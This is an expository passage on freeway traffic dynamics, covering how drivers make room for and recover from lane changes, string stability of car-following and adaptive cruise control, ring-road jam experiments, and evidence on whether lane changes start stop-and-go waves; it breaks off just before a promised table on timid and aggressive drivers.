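Chen, Knoop and colleagues (2023), in *How Gaps are Created during Anticipation of Lane Changes*, filmed three congested merges in Nanjing with a drone and analysed 3,840 lane changes in which the leader and the new follower stayed the same throughout. They defined anticipation as the time from when the lane-changing car began to move sideways until it reached the edge of the target lane. During that time, 68% of new followers dropped back further than their speed required, and the gap ahead of them grew by 5.4 metres on average. That is about a third of a normal spacing at 8 metres per second, a typical speed in these recordings.

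These drivers made the extra room mostly by not keeping up with their leaders, rather than by braking. The leaders sped up by 0.63 metres per second on average, while the drivers slowed by 0.23. The other 32% closed in on leaders who were slowing down, and their gaps shrank by 4.7 metres. Averaged over all 3,840 cases, the gap grew by about 2.2 metres.

Chen and colleagues sorted drivers by how their following changed, so a large increase in the first group partly results from the sorting. They also had no comparison group of drivers whom nobody was trying to move in front of. The differences between the two groups are better evidence that the lane changer affected the drivers behind. Both groups had been following their leaders at about the same time interval, but those who dropped back were closer behind the lane changer (1.45 seconds against 2.12). Drivers were also more likely to drop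 back if the lane changer was slower than they were. Yang, Wang and Quddus, whose earlier work Chen and colleagues cite, found that 44% of 5,339 new followers braked during anticipation.

In *Modeling the impact of lane-changing's anticipation on car-following behavior* (2023), the same team estimated which vehicle the new follower was responding to. They worked backwards from the new follower's path to an imaginary leader that would have produced it under Newell's rule. In one example, this imaginary leader started level with the real leader and had dropped back to the lane changer by the end of anticipation. In another, it dropped back only about halfway. A simulation in which the new follower switched to following the lane changer as soon as the lane changer moved sideways put the new follower too far back. Drivers seem to shift their attention gradually, and some never shift it completely.

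### Relaxation

Even if the new follower has made some room, the spacings are often still short when the lane-changing car arrives. Applied strictly, Newell's rule gives a speed of (17.4 − 10.7) / 1.6 = 4.2 metres per second for a spacing of 17.4 metres, so the new follower in the example would have to slow by almost 11 metres per second instantly.

After a short-gap lane change, drivers usually tolerate the short spacing and lengthen it over many seconds. Relaxation is the period from when the car enters the lane until the spacing is normal again for the current speed. The lane changer and the new follower can both go through it, since either may have a short spacing ahead.

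Keane and Gao (2021), in *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics*, calculated how a driver in a lane moving at 20 metres per second would respond to suddenly having 17 metres less spacing. Without relaxation, their version of Newell's model immediately cut the driver's speed by 11 metres per second, but with a relaxation time of 15 seconds, the speed fell by only about 1.1. They also pointed to recordings from Interstate 80, where cars merged at abnormally short spacings without any immediate drop in speed. But some of those cars soon moved to a less congested lane, so drivers did not have to restore every short spacing.

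Laval and Leclercq (2008), in *Microscopic modeling of the relaxation phenomenon using a macroscopic lane-changing model*, set out to reproduce this behaviour near congested on-ramps. Their model needs one extra quantity to do it, which is how much slower than the vehicle ahead a driver is willing to go while the spacing recovers. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed,

relaxation time = missing spacing / accepted speed difference

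A driver who is missing 17.4 metres and accepts a difference of 1.13 metres per second therefore needs about 15 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is accelerating, relaxation takes longer, because the normal spacing grows with speed. The slides for *Lagrangian Resolution of the Multilane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model* (2007), in which Laval and Leclercq presented the model, include a formula for this case. Written with τ, it is

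relaxation time = ((v + w) / a) × (exp(a × τ × m / ε) − 1)

Here v is the initial speed of the vehicle ahead, a is its acceleration, w is the wave speed, m is the missing share of a normal spacing and ε is the accepted speed difference. If the vehicle ahead accelerates from 15 metres per second at 0.5 metres per second squared, the same driver needs about 18 seconds.

The two drivers' speed differences add up. In the gentle version of the example, the lane changer might drive 0.75 metres per second slower than its leader, and the new follower 0.75 slower than the lane changer. The new follower is then 1.5 metres per second slower than the rest of the lane, even though neither driver accepts a large difference.

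### How long relaxation lasts

Spacing alone does not show when relaxation is over, because the normal spacing changes with speed. In *Passing rates to measure relaxation and impact of lane-changing in congestion*, Duret, Ahn and Buisson (2010) instead drew lines across the time-space diagram at the slope of the wave speed and measured how long each line took to get from one vehicle to the next. Under Newell's rule, this time is τ at any speed. It was about 1.4 seconds in undisturbed traffic and 0.6 seconds just after a short-gap lane change on Interstate 80. Relaxation ended when it returned to normal.

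| Road | Driver | Vehicle pairs | Accepted speed difference (m/s) | Relaxation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 80, inner lanes | Lane changer | 93 | 1.13 | 14 |
| Interstate 80, inner lanes | New follower | 37 | 1.38 | 12 |
| Interstate 80, shoulder lane | Lane changer | 39 | 1.22 | 15 |
| Interstate 80, shoulder lane | New follower | 30 | 1.93 | 15 |
| US 101, inner lanes | Lane changer | 22 | 1.05 | 16 |
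| US 101, inner lanes | New follower | 11 | 0.99 | 15 |

Most of the recovery happens early. On Interstate 80, it was more than 80% complete after 7.5 seconds. Drivers accepted the shortest spacings in the shoulder lane, where traffic was merging from a ramp.

These figures describe only short-gap lane changes. Duret and colleagues kept only pairs of vehicles that were initially less than a second apart, measured along the slanted lines, and they needed 30 seconds of observation after each change. The traffic was moving at only about 5 metres per second, so drivers had less distance to regain than in the example, and the durations may not apply to faster traffic.

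In *Empirics and models of fragmented lane changes*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that new followers were back to normal after 15 to 17 seconds. But they used the same Interstate 80 recordings, so the close agreement is not independent confirmation. Other estimates are longer. In *Application of relaxation procedure for lane changing in microscopic simulation models*, Cohen (2004) described short following distances that lasted 20 seconds or more. In *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change Disruptions*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues put the typical duration at 20 to 30 seconds for human drivers, and noted that ACC with a fixed time gap does not tolerate short gaps in this way. The process slows as it nears completion, so some of the spread could come from where researchers mark its end.

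In *The effects of lane-changing on the immediate follower*, Zheng, Ahn and colleagues (2013) concluded that anticipation and relaxation differ but that a single model can describe both reasonably well. When Chen and colleagues applied that model to their Nanjing data, it was barely better than chance at predicting which new followers would drop back during anticipation. The model assumes that all of them do, but about a third did not.

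Zheng and colleagues also found that lane changes made timid drivers, who respond late and keep long spacings, less timid afterwards, and made aggressive drivers less aggressive. Part of this could be a statistical effect, since a driver who is unusually far back at one moment will probably be closer to average later, with or without a lane change.

### How the slowdown reaches the vehicles behind

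The lane change leaves the second car behind the lane changer with normal spacing, so that car slows only because the new follower does. The slowdown then passes upstream from car to car as a deceleration wave. Under Newell's rule, the tenth car behind the new follower also drives at 10 metres per second for 7 seconds in the abrupt version of the example.

Each driver in the line loses the same 34.7 metres unless someone has room to spare. A driver whose spacing is 20 metres longer than normal can close up by that amount, so the drivers behind lose only about 15 metres. A few such drivers can end the disturbance, but dense traffic may not have any nearby.

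In *Modeling the impact of lane-changing's anticipation on car-following behavior*, Chen and colleagues tested how well Newell's rule, in which each vehicle simply copies the one ahead, describes the first few vehicles. They selected 35 oscillations that formed or grew during anticipation, each with at least five vehicles and no other lane change. The average position error was 1.2 metres when they simulated the new follower accurately and applied Newell's rule to the vehicles behind it, compared with 9.0 metres when they ignored the lane changer. The new follower's reaction therefore accounted for much of what happened to the cars behind. However, a slowdown that grows only slightly from car to car would be hard to notice in such short lines. The 35 cases also do not show how often lane changes cause oscillations, because the team selected only cases with a visible oscillation.

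Meanwhile, the follower in the original lane has gained room. Wang and Coifman (2008), in *The Effect of Lane-Change Maneuvers on a Simplified Car-Following Theory*, found that drivers take much longer to respond to a vehicle that leaves their lane than to one that enters, and that this imbalance travels upstream. If so, the target lane slows down before the original lane benefits. Ma and Ahn's results seem to conflict with this, since the disturbance was shorter for followers in the original lane. The findings are hard to reconcile unless the studies measured different parts of the response.

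Spacings eventually return to normal in both lanes. Duret and colleagues compared groups of about ten vehicles before and after one or two cars moved in or out, and found no significant difference in the time between vehicles along the slanted lines. They concluded that lane changes have no long-term effect on congested traffic. But this measure stays the same at any speed as long as drivers keep normal spacings, so it cannot detect a slowdown that is still travelling upstream.

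### What makes a lane change disruptive

The size of the gap determines how much spacing drivers have to restore. The speed difference matters because the new follower closes in on a slow lane changer while that car accelerates. The table shows the two effects separately for a lane moving at 15 metres per second. In every row, the car enters halfway between the leader and the new follower, then changes speed at 1.5 metres per second squared until it matches the lane. The fourth column shows the spacing when the speeds match, assuming the new follower has not slowed.

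| Spacing before the change (m) | Entry speed (m/s) | New follower's spacing on entry (m) | Spacing when speeds match (m) | Distance the new follower must lose (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7 | 18 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 34.7 |
| 34.7 | 15 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| 34.7 | 10 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| 34.7 | 5 | 17.4 | collision | 50.7 |
| 104.1 | 15 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0 |
| 104.1 | 10 | 52.1 | 43.7 | 0 |
| 104.1 | 5 | 52.1 | 18.7 | 16.0 |

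When the car enters a short gap at 18 metres per second, it is moving faster than its new follower, so the spacing between them grows for two seconds and the follower does not have to brake immediately. But the car soon has to slow down for its own leader, and the follower still has to drop back 34.7 metres, although the high entry speed gives it more time to do so.

A large gap can also be less safe than it looks. If the leader and the new follower are three normal spacings apart, a car can enter between them at 10 metres per second without making anyone slow down. If it enters at 5 metres per second, it uses up 33 metres of the room behind it and opens a void of the same length ahead, so the new follower has to drop back.

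Drivers often reduce this effect by accelerating before they change lanes. In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) found that the target lane was usually faster, but its speed advantage shrank just before the change because lane changers were already speeding up. The pattern was very noisy, so many drivers must have entered without matching the lane's speed.

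The effect of the sideways movement is less clear. A slow move gives the new follower more warning, but the car also takes up room in both lanes for longer. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues examined 1,064 lane changes on Interstate 80 and found that drivers paused partway in 270. These took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for continuous ones. The cars that paused typically started out faster than the new follower and closer to it, much like the fast car in the table. Their gap to the new follower grew by 4.6 metres during the manoeuvre, compared with 0.4 metres in continuous lane changes.

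In continuous lane changes, the new followers were already dropping back ten seconds before the car crossed the line. When the car paused, they started only about six seconds before the crossing, possibly because they were not yet sure it would move in. After the crossing, the two groups recovered similarly. Pauses were most common near the on-ramp, where up to 40% of lane changes included one in some places, so the effect of pausing is difficult to separate from that of an urgent merge.

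The new follower's reaction matters most when the gap is short but the speeds are similar. If the car enters a normal spacing at 10 metres per second, the new follower would have only 4 metres of clear road left by the time the speeds matched, and nearly any driver would brake. If it enters at 15 metres per second, the spacing stays at 17.4 metres. A driver who tolerates that for a while can ease back at 13.5 metres per second, while one who wants a normal spacing right away may brake to 10 or below. The same lane change can therefore cause a mild or an abrupt slowdown for the cars behind.

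## String instability and why small disturbances grow

When a car changes lanes into a short gap, its new follower slows down, and the dip in speed passes to the cars behind. Under Newell's rule the dip stays the same size, but real drivers and cruise controllers respond differently, so its size changes as it passes back. A line of vehicles is string stable if a small disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next, and string unstable if it grows.

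Local stability concerns a single car behind a single leader. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) define it with a leader that holds a constant speed. The follower is locally stable if its spacing returns to normal after a disturbance. Nearly every sensible way of driving is locally stable, but many are still string unstable.

### How a car can settle down and still pass on a larger dip

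Suppose a leader slows from 15 to 13 metres per second and stays there. The follower keeps an extra 1.2 metres of gap for every metre per second of speed, so at the lower speed its gap should be 2.4 metres shorter. The gap shrinks while the follower is faster than the leader. If the follower copied the leader's speed changes 1.2 seconds late, it would close in by the required 2.4 metres and then match the leader's speed.

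A follower that slows more gradually closes in further. The cruise controller in the worked example below takes 4 seconds to slow to 13 metres per second, and by then it has closed in by 4.4 metres. It is now 2 metres too close, and it can regain that distance only by driving more slowly than the leader for a while. Its speed falls to 12.4 metres per second, 6.7 seconds after the leader slowed, then rises slightly above 13 and settles.

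Each swing is about 30% as large as the one before, so the car is locally stable. But the leader slowed by 2 metres per second and the follower by 2.6, so the next car has to respond to a larger drop.

### The condition for string stability

In many models, a vehicle's acceleration depends on its spacing, its own speed and the relative speed, which is the leader's speed minus its own. Three numbers describe how such a vehicle responds to small disturbances:

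- F is the extra acceleration for each additional metre of spacing.
- G is the extra acceleration for each metre per second by which the leader is faster.
- H is the reduction in acceleration for each additional metre per second of the vehicle's own speed, if spacing and relative speed stay the same.

For identical vehicles that respond without delay, Orosz, Wilson and Stépán (2010), in *Traffic jams*, give the condition for string stability as

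F < H²/2 + G × H

A strong response to spacing (F) makes the condition harder to meet because spacing errors appear late. They build up only after the two speeds have differed for some time, and they remain after the speeds match, so the follower keeps braking after the leader has stopped braking. Relative speed changes as soon as the leader slows and returns to zero when the speeds match, so a strong response to it (G) helps. H also helps, because a car that has already slowed down needs less room and so stops braking sooner.

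Dividing both sides by H gives F/H < H/2 + G. The left side is how much a driver's steady speed rises for each extra metre of spacing. Drivers who follow closely change speed a lot for each metre, so they need to respond more strongly to speed to remain stable.

Local stability is much easier to achieve because it requires only that F and G + H are positive. Orosz and colleagues also show that the string condition is the same for an endless road, a ring of many cars and a platoon behind a leader, provided all drivers respond without delay.

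### A worked example with a constant-time-gap controller

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe ACC with this rule:

acceleration = k1 × (gap − standstill gap − T × speed) + k2 × relative speed

The part in brackets is the spacing error. T is the gap the controller adds for each unit of speed, so it has the same role as τ in Newell's rule. For this controller F is k1, G is k2 and H is k1 × T. Putting these into the condition and dividing by k1 gives

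k1 × T²/2 + k2 × T > 1

The standstill gap has dropped out, so leaving more room when stopped does not make the line any more stable.

With k1 = 0.23 per second squared, k2 = 0.07 per second and T = 1.2 seconds, the first term is 0.166 and the second is 0.084. Their sum is 0.25, far below 1, so the string is unstable.

How quickly a disturbance grows depends on its period, the time from one dip to the next. With ω = 2π / period,

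growth per car = √[(k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k2 + k1T)²ω²)]

| Period of the disturbance (s) | Size after one car | Size after five cars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | less than 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 1.32 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

Every disturbance with a period longer than 10.7 seconds grows from car to car. A speed variation of 1 metre per second that repeats every 21 seconds becomes about 4 metres per second by the fifth car. Growth is fastest at periods of around 15 seconds because this controller oscillates with a period of about 14 seconds as it settles behind a leader, and disturbances with a similar period reinforce that oscillation.

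With the same k1 and k2, the string becomes stable only when T reaches about 2.7 seconds. At 30 mph, with the earlier standstill spacing of 10.7 metres, raising T from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds lengthens the gaps enough to cut the flow from 1,800 to about 1,030 vehicles per hour. The alternative is to keep T at 1.2 seconds and raise k2 to 0.70, which makes the car brake ten times as hard for the same difference in speed. Passengers would notice the harder braking, and Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the string instability of commercial ACC partly to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride.

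### Where the linear calculation stops being valid

The calculation is linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles the response, but this is accurate only for small disturbances. In the example, a variation of 1 metre per second would grow to 16 metres per second at the tenth car. If the lane is moving at 15 metres per second, that car would have to drive backward. It would also have to brake at almost 5 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking.

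Real disturbances stop growing when cars reach a standstill, their free speed or the limits of their brakes and engines. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, accounted for limits on speed and acceleration by replacing each limit with a response that weakens as the oscillation gets larger. Their results matched simulations better than the linear method's did. The linear method was sometimes wrong about whether a disturbance would grow.

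Limits on acceleration and braking can also matter in a string-stable line. In one of Li and Zhou's examples, an automated truck that can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared follows a car whose acceleration varies by up to 3. A string-stable controller might reduce the acceleration required of the truck to 2, but that is still above the truck's limit.

The growth figures also describe a disturbance that repeats at a fixed period. A single dip in speed behaves like a mixture of many periods. The line of cars damps the short ones and amplifies the long ones, so the dip can shrink at first and grow later. Gunter and colleagues simulated this using a controller fitted to a real car at its longest following setting. A sudden braking dip shrank over the first 15 cars but began to grow again in lines of more than about 30 cars.

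### Growth upstream and growth at a fixed place

In convective instability, each car passes on a larger dip in speed than it received, but the whole disturbance moves upstream, so traffic can return to normal at the place where it started. In absolute instability, the disturbance also grows at that place and eventually spreads in both directions.

*Modelling supported driving as an optimal control cycle* (2014) distinguishes convective from absolute instability by the speeds of the disturbance's two edges. The instability is convective if both edges travel upstream, and absolute if one travels upstream and the other downstream. The paper also allows for a disturbance that moves entirely downstream.

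Whether an instability is convective or absolute depends on whether the observer moves with the cars or stands beside the road. Mitarai and Nakanishi point out in *Spatio-temporal structure of traffic flow in a system with an open boundary* that if drivers respond only to the vehicle ahead, the instability is always convective for an observer moving with the cars. Once a driver has passed through a disturbance, it affects only the cars behind. An observer beside the road could see either kind of instability.

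In *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010) use convective instability to explain why congested freeway traffic is often fairly steady near a bottleneck but oscillates more and more strongly further upstream. A detector next to a busy merge could therefore record little variation even when the merge is causing stop-and-go waves a few kilometres upstream.

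### Large disturbances in otherwise stable traffic

The linear condition also says nothing about large disturbances in traffic that is stable against small ones. Orosz and colleagues studied this with 33 simulated cars on a ring, whose drivers responded to spacing and relative speed after a reaction time. Depending on the average spacing, the simulated traffic behaved in one of three ways:

1. In very light or very dense traffic, every disturbance died out.
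2. At intermediate densities, even a tiny disturbance grew into a stop-and-go wave.
3. In the ranges between these, small disturbances died out but large ones grew into waves.

In one run from the third group, all the cars started at the same speed and spacing except for one, which started slower and closer to its leader. This disturbance was large enough to grow into a full stop-and-go wave as it moved upstream. A smaller one would have faded. The disturbance at the threshold between fading and growing resembles a driver briefly tapping the brake, and it gets smaller as traffic approaches the density at which every disturbance grows.

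The new follower's reaction therefore matters more than the linear theory would suggest. The new follower can make the same room with a long, mild slowdown or a short, sharp one, but in traffic with a threshold of this kind, one might fade while the other starts a wave. Which one fades would depend on how the drivers behind respond to both the length and depth of a slowdown.

### Reaction time and density

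Reaction time is easy to confuse with two other delays. Orosz and colleagues give typical values for all three:

| Quantity | Meaning | Typical value (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Delay before the driver starts to respond | 0.5–1.5 |
| Speed-adaptation time | Time the car needs to approach the desired speed | 1–10 |
| Desired time gap | Gap the driver likes to keep, divided by speed | 1–2 |

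Some models set reaction time equal to the time gap. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* argues against this because reaction time is mainly physiological, whereas the time gap reflects driving style, so a driver with quick reactions may still keep a large time gap.

The controller in the worked example has no reaction time, but it is unstable because it adapts its speed too slowly for the gap it keeps. Adding a one-second delay to everything it measures raises growth per car from 1.32 to 1.41 for a 21-second period and from 1.50 to 2.29 for a 15-second one. If the delay exceeds about 1.3 seconds, the car also loses local stability, and its swings grow even behind a steady leader.

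This agrees with earlier work by Kesting and Treiber, summarised by Mankowski and colleagues. It found that slow speed adaptation was the main cause of long waves that grow along a line of cars, while long reaction times added short waves and local instability. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) shows how reaction delay works in a simulated platoon of seven cars. The second driver responds late to a slight slowdown, finds the gap too short, overcorrects, and then responds late to the result of that correction.

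Density affects stability by changing how strongly speed depends on spacing. On a nearly empty road, an extra metre of spacing doesn't change a driver's speed, so F is zero and small disturbances die out. In congested traffic, speed depends more strongly on spacing, and disturbances can grow. Many models also assume that this dependence weakens again close to a standstill, which is why their unstable range lies at intermediate densities.

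A rule that Newell published in 1961 makes the connection with reaction time simple. In this rule, drivers choose their speed according to the spacing they saw one reaction time ago. For a long line of cars, Mankowski and colleagues give the condition for instability as

reaction time × change in speed per metre of spacing > 1/2

With the triangular relation used earlier, speed in congested traffic rises by 1/1.6, or 0.625, metres per second for each extra metre of spacing. The critical reaction time is therefore 0.8 seconds, well within the typical human range. In the curved relation that Mankowski and colleagues used, speed depends more strongly on spacing as cars get closer, so drivers in denser traffic must react faster for the flow to stay stable.

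### Jams on a ring road

Experiments on closed tracks have tested whether human drivers produce this instability without any lane changes. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) put 22 cars on a flat, single-lane ring 230 metres in circumference. The drivers started almost evenly spaced at about 30 km/h and were told to follow the car ahead safely while trying to maintain that speed.

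Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in spacing appeared and grew until some cars had to stop briefly. An image taken three minutes after the smooth stage shows a five-car jam. Cars kept joining the jam at the back and leaving at the front, so it moved backward at about 20 km/h (12 mph), while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. Stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24 move backward at close to the same speed as the jam. A run with 23 cars also produced a jam.

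*Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) describes a jam in a circuit experiment that appeared about ten minutes after the cars began to move uniformly. The two accounts may cover different runs or use different starting times.

Sugiyama and colleagues did not report growth per car, but a rough estimate is possible. A disturbance that travels backward at 20 km/h meets cars coming toward it at 30 km/h. With 10.5 metres from one car to the next, it passes a car every 0.75 seconds, or about 240 cars in three minutes (each car many times over). A variation of 0.5 metres per second would have to grow by only a little over 1% per car to bring cars moving at 8 metres per second to a complete stop. Even a very weak instability therefore shows up on the ring, because the disturbance can never leave. On an open road, the disturbance might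 reach the end of the dense traffic long before anyone had to stop.

The drivers also had much shorter time gaps than in the freeway examples, roughly 0.8 seconds if the cars were about 4 metres long. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledged that this combination of speed and spacing was hard to maintain on such a short track.

The experiment showed that ordinary drivers can create a stop-and-go wave without lane changes, ramps or hills. Sugiyama and colleagues also called a bottleneck only a trigger for jams, not their essential origin. The ring experiment cannot settle that claim, because the researchers set the density themselves by choosing how many cars to put on the ring. On a freeway, something has to make the traffic that dense, and they noted that bottlenecks do.

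### The density at which jams form

Some of the same researchers later varied the number of cars. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive identical small cars around a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. Over two days, the students drove in groups of 10 to 40 cars, again aiming for 30 km/h, while a laser scanner tracked the cars.

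On the second day, 25 cars ran smoothly and 30 cars formed a clear stop-and-go wave. In the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, both smooth and jammed flow occurred at the same density, which would happen if only a large enough disturbance could start a jam. With 34 cars, clusters of slow cars appeared and disappeared. Tadaki and colleagues put the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The critical density on Japanese expressways is much lower, about 0.025 cars per metre. Free traffic there moves three times as fast, and the researchers argued that drivers therefore need three times the spacing.

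On the first day, by contrast, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more variable as the ring filled up, even though one session had 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left that day's sessions, apart from the warm-ups, out of their estimate because the drivers did not seem to be going as fast as they wanted. This is reasonable for studying normal driving, but the excluded sessions suggest that crowding alone does not produce a jam if everyone drives gently.

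### A platoon of 25 cars on an open road

A disturbance on an open road passes each car only once, so its changes along the line are easier to see. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) sent a platoon of 25 cars along a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The first driver held a constant speed, with cruise control at the higher speeds. The others drove normally but were not allowed to overtake, and no outside traffic interfered. GPS recorded every car's position and speed ten times a second. The researchers repeated the experiment with the cars in a different order.

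Speeds varied more and more toward the back of the platoon. At moderate leader speeds, the variation among the rear cars exceeded 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some rear cars occasionally stopped, and at 7 km/h they had to stop repeatedly. None of these drivers was responding to a lane change, and the leader's speed was almost steady, so the variation came from the way people followed one another.

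Jiang and colleagues measured growth by the standard deviation of each car's speed. At low leader speeds, the standard deviation rose by about the same amount from one car to the next. At higher speeds, it rose quickly near the front of the platoon and more slowly toward the back. By contrast, the controller in the worked example multiplies a 21-second disturbance by 1.32 at every car, which would make it more than 800 times its original size after 24 followers.

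Four standard models also failed to match this pattern. In each, the variation grew slowly at first and then faster, even with random noise added to the acceleration. *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) describes this accelerating growth as typical of models without randomness. Jiang and colleagues list only one set of parameters for each standard model, so other settings might have come closer. But the shape of the curve is a more serious problem than its height, because constant amplification from car to car produces a curve that gets steeper until cars reach their speed limits.

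The recordings suggest a reason. One driver followed a car at a nearly constant 25 km/h with about 15 metres of spacing for almost three minutes, then let the spacing drift to more than 30 metres although neither car's speed had changed much. Drivers may not mind small changes in spacing when both cars move at similar speeds, or their preferred spacing may change over time. Jiang and colleagues modified the models so that the preferred spacing or time gap varied randomly. All four models then produced the right kind of curve, and one, with time gaps from 0.5 to 1.9 seconds, also came close to the measured values.

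This makes it harder to say how much of the growth was string instability in the strict sense. If every driver copied the car ahead perfectly but added some random variation, the variation would still build up along the platoon in proportion to the square root of the number of cars, even though no driver amplified the dip they received. The curves at higher speeds bend in roughly this way. The steady growth at low speeds is faster than a square root, which suggests some amplification. The difference matters for a lane change because amplification would make the new follower's dip larger with each car, whereas random variation would only add other dips to it.

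The analysis covered speeds only up to 50 km/h because the road was too short for the platoon to hold a higher speed for long. At 55 km/h, the platoon could drive steadily for only about two minutes, which leaves little time to observe slow waves in a line of 25 cars.

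## Do lane changes or following behaviour start stop-and-go waves?

The claim that lane changes cause stop-and-go traffic can mean that they start waves, that they make existing waves grow, or that waves could not form without them. The evidence is different for each.

Waves can form without lane changes. Drivers have produced them on single-lane rings and in platoons where nobody could overtake, and Ji and colleagues describe a consensus that waves can arise with or without an outside disturbance. But lane changes could still start most of the waves on freeways. A small fluctuation has unlimited time to grow on a ring, whereas on a freeway a car can move in at any moment and make the driver behind slow by 5 metres per second within a few seconds.

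### Lane changes as triggers

In *Freeway Traffic Oscillations*, Mauch and Cassidy observed oscillations that arose only in queues and had periods of several minutes. New oscillations formed near ramp interchanges in moderately dense queues and grew to full size as they moved upstream. Their formation was strongly correlated with lane changing, and Mauch and Cassidy concluded that random lane changes triggered them more than following behaviour did.

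The correlation between lane changes and stop-and-go waves has other possible explanations. Merging traffic makes the road denser near a ramp, which could make a lane less stable even if nobody moves into it. Drivers also leave a lane because it has slowed down, so a wave can cause lane changes as well as result from them.

The pattern was weaker in a very dense queue behind an incident, even though drivers there also changed lanes often near the interchanges. Frequent lane changes alone are therefore not enough to produce a strong pattern. It may have been weaker because crawling traffic can't slow down much further, or because such traffic is more stable, as many car-following models assume for traffic near a standstill.

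Ahn examined the lane changes themselves more closely, in work published with Cassidy in 2007. Cars moving into small gaps set off the oscillations, and more cars moving in made them grow. On the two freeway stretches, Ahn found no evidence that an oscillation had formed or grown through following behaviour alone. Ahn accepted that following must play some part, since oscillations also occur on single-lane roads, but judged it secondary on multi-lane freeways.

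Wang and Coifman suggest that drivers' slow response to cars leaving their lane is also a source of oscillations in queues. If two lanes exchange a car each, both can slow down for a while even though each still has the same number of cars.

### Fifty-three oscillations on two freeways

*Freeway traffic oscillations: Microscopic analysis of formations and propagations using Wavelet Transform* (Zheng, Ahn, Chen and Laval, 2011) traced 53 oscillations back to the vehicles where they began. The recordings came from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government project that filmed Interstate 80 near San Francisco and US 101 in Los Angeles in 2005.

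Drivers constantly make small speed adjustments, so it is hard to see exactly when one of them starts to slow for a wave. A wavelet transform helps by comparing the speed record with a short curve that has a hump in the middle and a dip on each side:

ψ(x) = (1 − x²) × exp(−x²/2)

The method works as follows:

1. Centre the curve on one moment in a vehicle's speed record, multiply the two together and add up the result.
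2. Repeat this for every moment and for many widths of the curve, from narrow to wide.
3. Square the results and average them over all the widths. This gives an "energy" for each moment.
4. Find the peaks in the energy and match them from one vehicle to the next.
5. Follow the matching peaks back to the first vehicle that has one, and check whether a lane change preceded it.

The hump and the dips cancel out at constant speed and, because the curve is symmetric, during steady braking or acceleration. The energy therefore peaks when a driver starts or stops braking, which is the moment the researchers need to identify.

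| Road | Oscillations | Began with a lane change | Began without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 80 | 18 | 16 (89%) | 2 |
| US 101 | 35 | 12 (34%) | 23 |
| Both | 53 | 28 (53%) | 25 |

The combined figure of 53% is not very useful as a general rate because it depends on how many oscillations each road contributed. The difference between the roads is more informative. If the oscillations were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 67 to 97% for Interstate 80 and 21 to 51% for US 101. The oscillations are not fully independent, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

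Most lane changes do not start a wave. In the Interstate 80 recordings, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues examined 1,064 lane changes, and Zheng and colleagues attributed 16 oscillations to lane changes. If the two counts cover similar parts of the recordings, fewer than 2% of lane changes started one of these oscillations.

Some lane changes may also have preceded oscillations by coincidence, because there were so many of them. The 1,064 lane changes over 45 minutes and six lanes average one every 15 seconds in each lane, so a driver who slows for some other reason will often do so soon after a nearby lane change. Checking for recent lane changes at randomly chosen moments without an oscillation would show how often the two coincide by chance. Coincidence can hardly explain the whole 89%, though, unless lane changes were much rarer on US 101, where only 34% of oscillations followed one.

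### Hills, distractions and timid drivers

On US 101, many oscillations formed near roadside work on an uphill stretch, without a lane change. Drivers may have slowed to look at the work, or lost speed on the hill without noticing. The two explanations are hard to separate because the work and the hill were in the same place.

*Theoretical investigation, simulation and empirical analysis of the growth pattern* (2018) supports the idea that some local cause starts the waves. It divided the leftmost lane of the same section into short cells and placed the origin of the oscillations in one of them, because average speeds rose sharply just downstream. Random fluctuations between drivers would be more likely to start waves in scattered places.

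Hills can hold up traffic even where there are no ramps. In *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling*, Schönhof and Helbing identified more than 240 traffic breakdowns in 165 days on 30 km of the German A5. They estimated that a gradient of 2 to 3% reduced capacity by about 110 vehicles per hour per lane, compared with 320 to 550 at the three junctions they listed.

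The 25 oscillations without a lane change are therefore not all cases of string instability. A driver who slows to look at roadside work is not responding to the car ahead. Following behaviour matters afterwards, when the drivers behind react to that slowdown.

In *A mechanism to describe the formation and propagation of stop-and-go waves*, Laval and Leclercq concluded from vehicle trajectories that timid and aggressive drivers turn small oscillations into stop-and-go waves. A timid driver lets the spacing grow longer than Newell's rule predicts, and an aggressive driver lets it become shorter.

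Suppose a lane is moving at 15 metres per second and one car slows to 10 for ten seconds. The table shows three possible drivers behind it. The timid driver opens up an extra 10 metres of space during the slowdown, the aggressive one closes up by 10 metres, and both return to their normal spacing over the next ten seconds.

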